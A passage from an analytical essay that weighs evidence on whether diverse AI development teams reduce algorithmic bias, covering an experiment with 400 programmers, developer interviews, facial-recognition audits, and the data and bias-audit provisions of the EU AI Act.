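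Robin Pocornie doesn't go as far. In 2020 her university in the Netherlands made students take exams with software that failed to detect her face. In *My fight against algorithmic bias* (2024), she calls demands for more diverse datasets well-intentioned but insufficient. She wants communities to control their own data, regular audits, and measures of success that include working conditions at data centres. She says nothing about who should be on development teams. She asked the university to stop using the software because it failed for students with darker skin, but she doesn't argue that monitoring students during exams is wrong in itself.

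Ait Si Abbou's argument about testing can't settle whether anyone should build a surveillance system. A team may find that its software recognises every member perfectly and still have good reason not to sell it to the police. Diversity could help if people who know what heavy policing is like persuaded the others to refuse the contract, but they would again need authority to do that.

### An experiment with 400 programmers

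Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested the effects of data and programmers' identity in one experiment. They recruited about 400 machine-learning engineers. Most were taking an intensive course at a large research university, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. Women made up 29 per cent of the engineers. About half were East Asian, 28 per cent white, 15 per cent Indian and about 5 per cent Black or Latino.

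Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores in a mathematics test from the kind of biographical details found in a job application. The training data came from an OECD survey of adult skills. The programs then predicted the scores of 20,000 other people. The researchers knew these people's real scores, so they could measure every error. They also had each program assess pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

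The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

| Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative sample | None |
| Sample without this flaw | None |
| Unrepresentative sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Unrepresentative sample | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting such samples |

Within each group they also varied the rewards for good performance.

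Biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. About a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who had it worked harder and responded more to the rewards. The researchers found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by women, members of minorities, or engineers who showed less unconscious bias on a psychological test about gender and careers.

The result for women is more informative because there must have been more than a hundred of them. Only about twenty engineers were Black or Latino, too few to say much about. The researchers assigned the data at random but couldn't assign gender, so women and men may have differed in other ways, such as experience.

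Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced the bias in their programs. But most of those who received it didn't follow its advice, and they produced worse programs than engineers who had received only the reminder. The reminder improved accuracy, mainly by making predictions less erratic rather than less biased. These results give only modest support to Ait Si Abbou's hope that developers who know about bias will remove it. They also don't prove that training works, because the engineers who understood the paper may already have been better programmers.

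#### Combining men's and women's predictions

One finding does favour mixed teams. Men's predictions tended to err in the same direction on the same people. When the researchers averaged predictions across genders, the errors cancelled out more often and accuracy improved.

If two programs each have random errors with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the error in their average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. In an example with invented numbers, where σ is 10 points, the error in the average has a standard deviation of about 8.7 points for programs by two men whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and about 7.1 points for programs by a man and a woman whose errors are uncorrelated.

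But averaging removes only errors that differ between the programs. If both programs also rate women 5 points too low, their average will be 5 points too low as well. Cowgill and colleagues describe an improvement in predictive performance, but they don't say in their summary that averaging narrowed the gap between women and men. A mixed team could therefore build a more accurate system that is just as unfair to women.

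The engineers also worked alone, and the researchers formed the "teams" afterwards by combining their predictions, so nobody could object or question a colleague's data. The flaw was an unrepresentative survey sample, which no engineer could notice from personal experience in the way a dark-skinned tester can notice that a camera has missed her face. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the idea that women handle any dataset more fairly than men do, but it barely tests Ait Si Abbou's claim that people notice when a product fails them.

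### What developers report

Developers who have worked in diverse teams often say the diversity helped. In *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026), 25 professionals described their work on four AI projects at one software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. The projects were a sign-language translator, predictive models for an oil and gas company, language models for education, and facial recognition for a cosmetics company. Sixteen of the participants were men, eight women and one non-binary. Twenty were white.

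The researchers held the interviews in June and July 2024 and grouped the answers into six benefits of diversity: noticing bias, empathy with users, attention to systemic discrimination, more inclusive decisions, a wider range of expertise, and a general safeguard against biased assumptions. Interviews of 23 to 42 minutes with at least 22 people would take longer than the stated total of 4 hours and 49 minutes, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

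Some answers are general opinions. One participant said that any team lacking diversity is more likely to build systems with cognitive bias, which restates the claim in question without giving evidence for it. Other answers describe specific events. A deaf colleague made one team rethink how users would interact with its product, and another participant said that having someone from the deaf community "completely changed the way we worked". One team revised its dataset to include people with vitiligo, which causes pale patches on the skin, because standard models had failed to represent them.

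These events are better evidence because they involve decisions that developers say they changed. But de Souza Santos and colleagues did not measure whether the finished products were fairer, and they had no homogeneous teams for comparison. No participant reported conflict over diversity, although other research on software teams has found it. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have given socially acceptable answers because they weren't anonymous to their interviewer. The researchers also asked how diversity helps to find and reduce bias, which gave participants little prompting to mention drawbacks.

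The deaf colleague's contribution is hard to classify as identity or expertise. Someone who uses sign language every day knows both the language and what it is like to depend on it. A hearing interpreter could have supplied part of that knowledge. According to one participant, the team would otherwise have spent a lot of effort and money trying to understand the problem, so at least part of the gain was speed.

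### Finding a fault sooner, or at all

Ait Si Abbou says only "perhaps" about Amazon's records, which leaves finding faults sooner as the main advantage of diverse teams. A team that finds a fault a week before release can spare every applicant an unfair score, but a year after release, thousands of people may already have received one. If nobody at the company thinks to test the system for a particular group, a fault affecting that group can remain until somebody outside the company looks.

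Those who put testing first can point out that three companies greatly reduced the errors in their facial-analysis products within seven months of Buolamwini and Gebru's audit. Wholesale changes of staff are unlikely to explain such a quick improvement, so the existing teams could evidently do much better once they saw the results for darker-skinned women. Ait Si Abbou can answer that it took two Black women, Buolamwini and Gebru, to show them those results.

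Each answer is right about a different stage of the work. Identity probably matters most while a problem is still unknown, and less once it is part of a standard test. Buolamwini's experience helped her ask the question, but to answer it she needed a balanced set of portraits and separate error rates for each group, a method that anyone can now copy. In Pioneers of AI, she insists that a scientist can have a hunch but has to test it.

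Buolamwini's story also shows the limits of having the right person on the team. As an undergraduate, she worked on a robot that was supposed to play peekaboo with her. It could detect her fair-skinned roommate but had trouble detecting her, and according to the podcast's host, Rana el Kaliouby, she did not pursue the problem. Later, at MIT, she worked on a mirror that would lay a digital mask over her reflection, using existing code from the internet, as programmers usually do. "I was the black computer scientist," she says, who built a mirror that did not detect her own face. She agrees that diverse people are important, but argues that they can still perpetuate discrimination if their working methods stay the same.

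A diverse team may notice that a component fails but be unable to repair it. This problem is common because developers now often build on components and models from other companies. The team can choose another component, complain to the supplier or delay the product, but all of these require time and authority.

El Kaliouby gives an example from her own company, Affectiva, which made software for recognising emotions. A major client in China complained that the software wasn't detecting its users' smiles. Affectiva found that it had too few Chinese faces in its data and had not checked results separately for different groups. El Kaliouby is a woman with a Middle Eastern background, but that did not help her company see that its product failed Chinese users. No team can include someone from every group that might use its product, so it has to rely on systematic tests and complaints for the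 groups it lacks.

Complaints are an unreliable substitute. Pocornie needed months to find the right office at her university, which then refused to drop the software. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in an interim judgment that her evidence was enough to suggest algorithmic discrimination. In October 2023, after the university responded, the institute concluded that the software might be discriminatory but that discrimination in her case had not been proven. If a computer scientist who knew what had gone wrong couldn't prove it, an applicant who never learns that software rejected her has little chance. This supports Müller's call for collective lawsuits and is also a reason to find faults before release.

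### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets compulsory rules for data but leaves the make-up of teams to companies. Article 10 requires the data used to train high-risk systems, including most software for selecting job applicants, to meet quality standards. According to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, providers must also have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

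Article 95 of the EU AI Act, which deals with voluntary codes of conduct, lists "the establishment of inclusive and diverse development teams" among the possible aims of such codes, according to the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Recital 165, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also mentions gender balance. Both measures are voluntary, so a company that ignores them doesn't break the Act.

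The Omnibus did not change that, as its only amendment to Article 95 concerns the interests of smaller companies. There are reasonable grounds for treating teams more leniently than data. A start-up with four developers can't represent society, and an employer that selects staff by ethnicity or sex may break discrimination law. The evidence that a particular mix of people produces fairer software is also much weaker than the evidence that biased data produce biased predictions.

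But the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cobalt, postponed the binding requirements for recruiting software and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore sell a recruiting tool to private employers before December 2027 and never have to meet Article 10, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

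In the meantime, the Act's new Article 4a makes audits easier. To check whether its system disadvantages a group, a company may need sensitive information such as ethnic origin or health, which data protection law restricts. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such information to find and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, such as an employer with a recruiting tool. It applies only when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, won't do, and companies must delete the information once they have corrected the bias. The article specifically mentions systems whose results influence their later input, as in the feedback loop in Ait Si Abbou's recruiting example.

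Outside the high-risk category, Article 4a permits such checks but does not require them. Even under Article 10, providers have to work out for themselves which biases are likely. Someone in the company must think of deaf applicants, or of women with dark skin, before anyone can check the data for them, and a more varied team is more likely to include that person.
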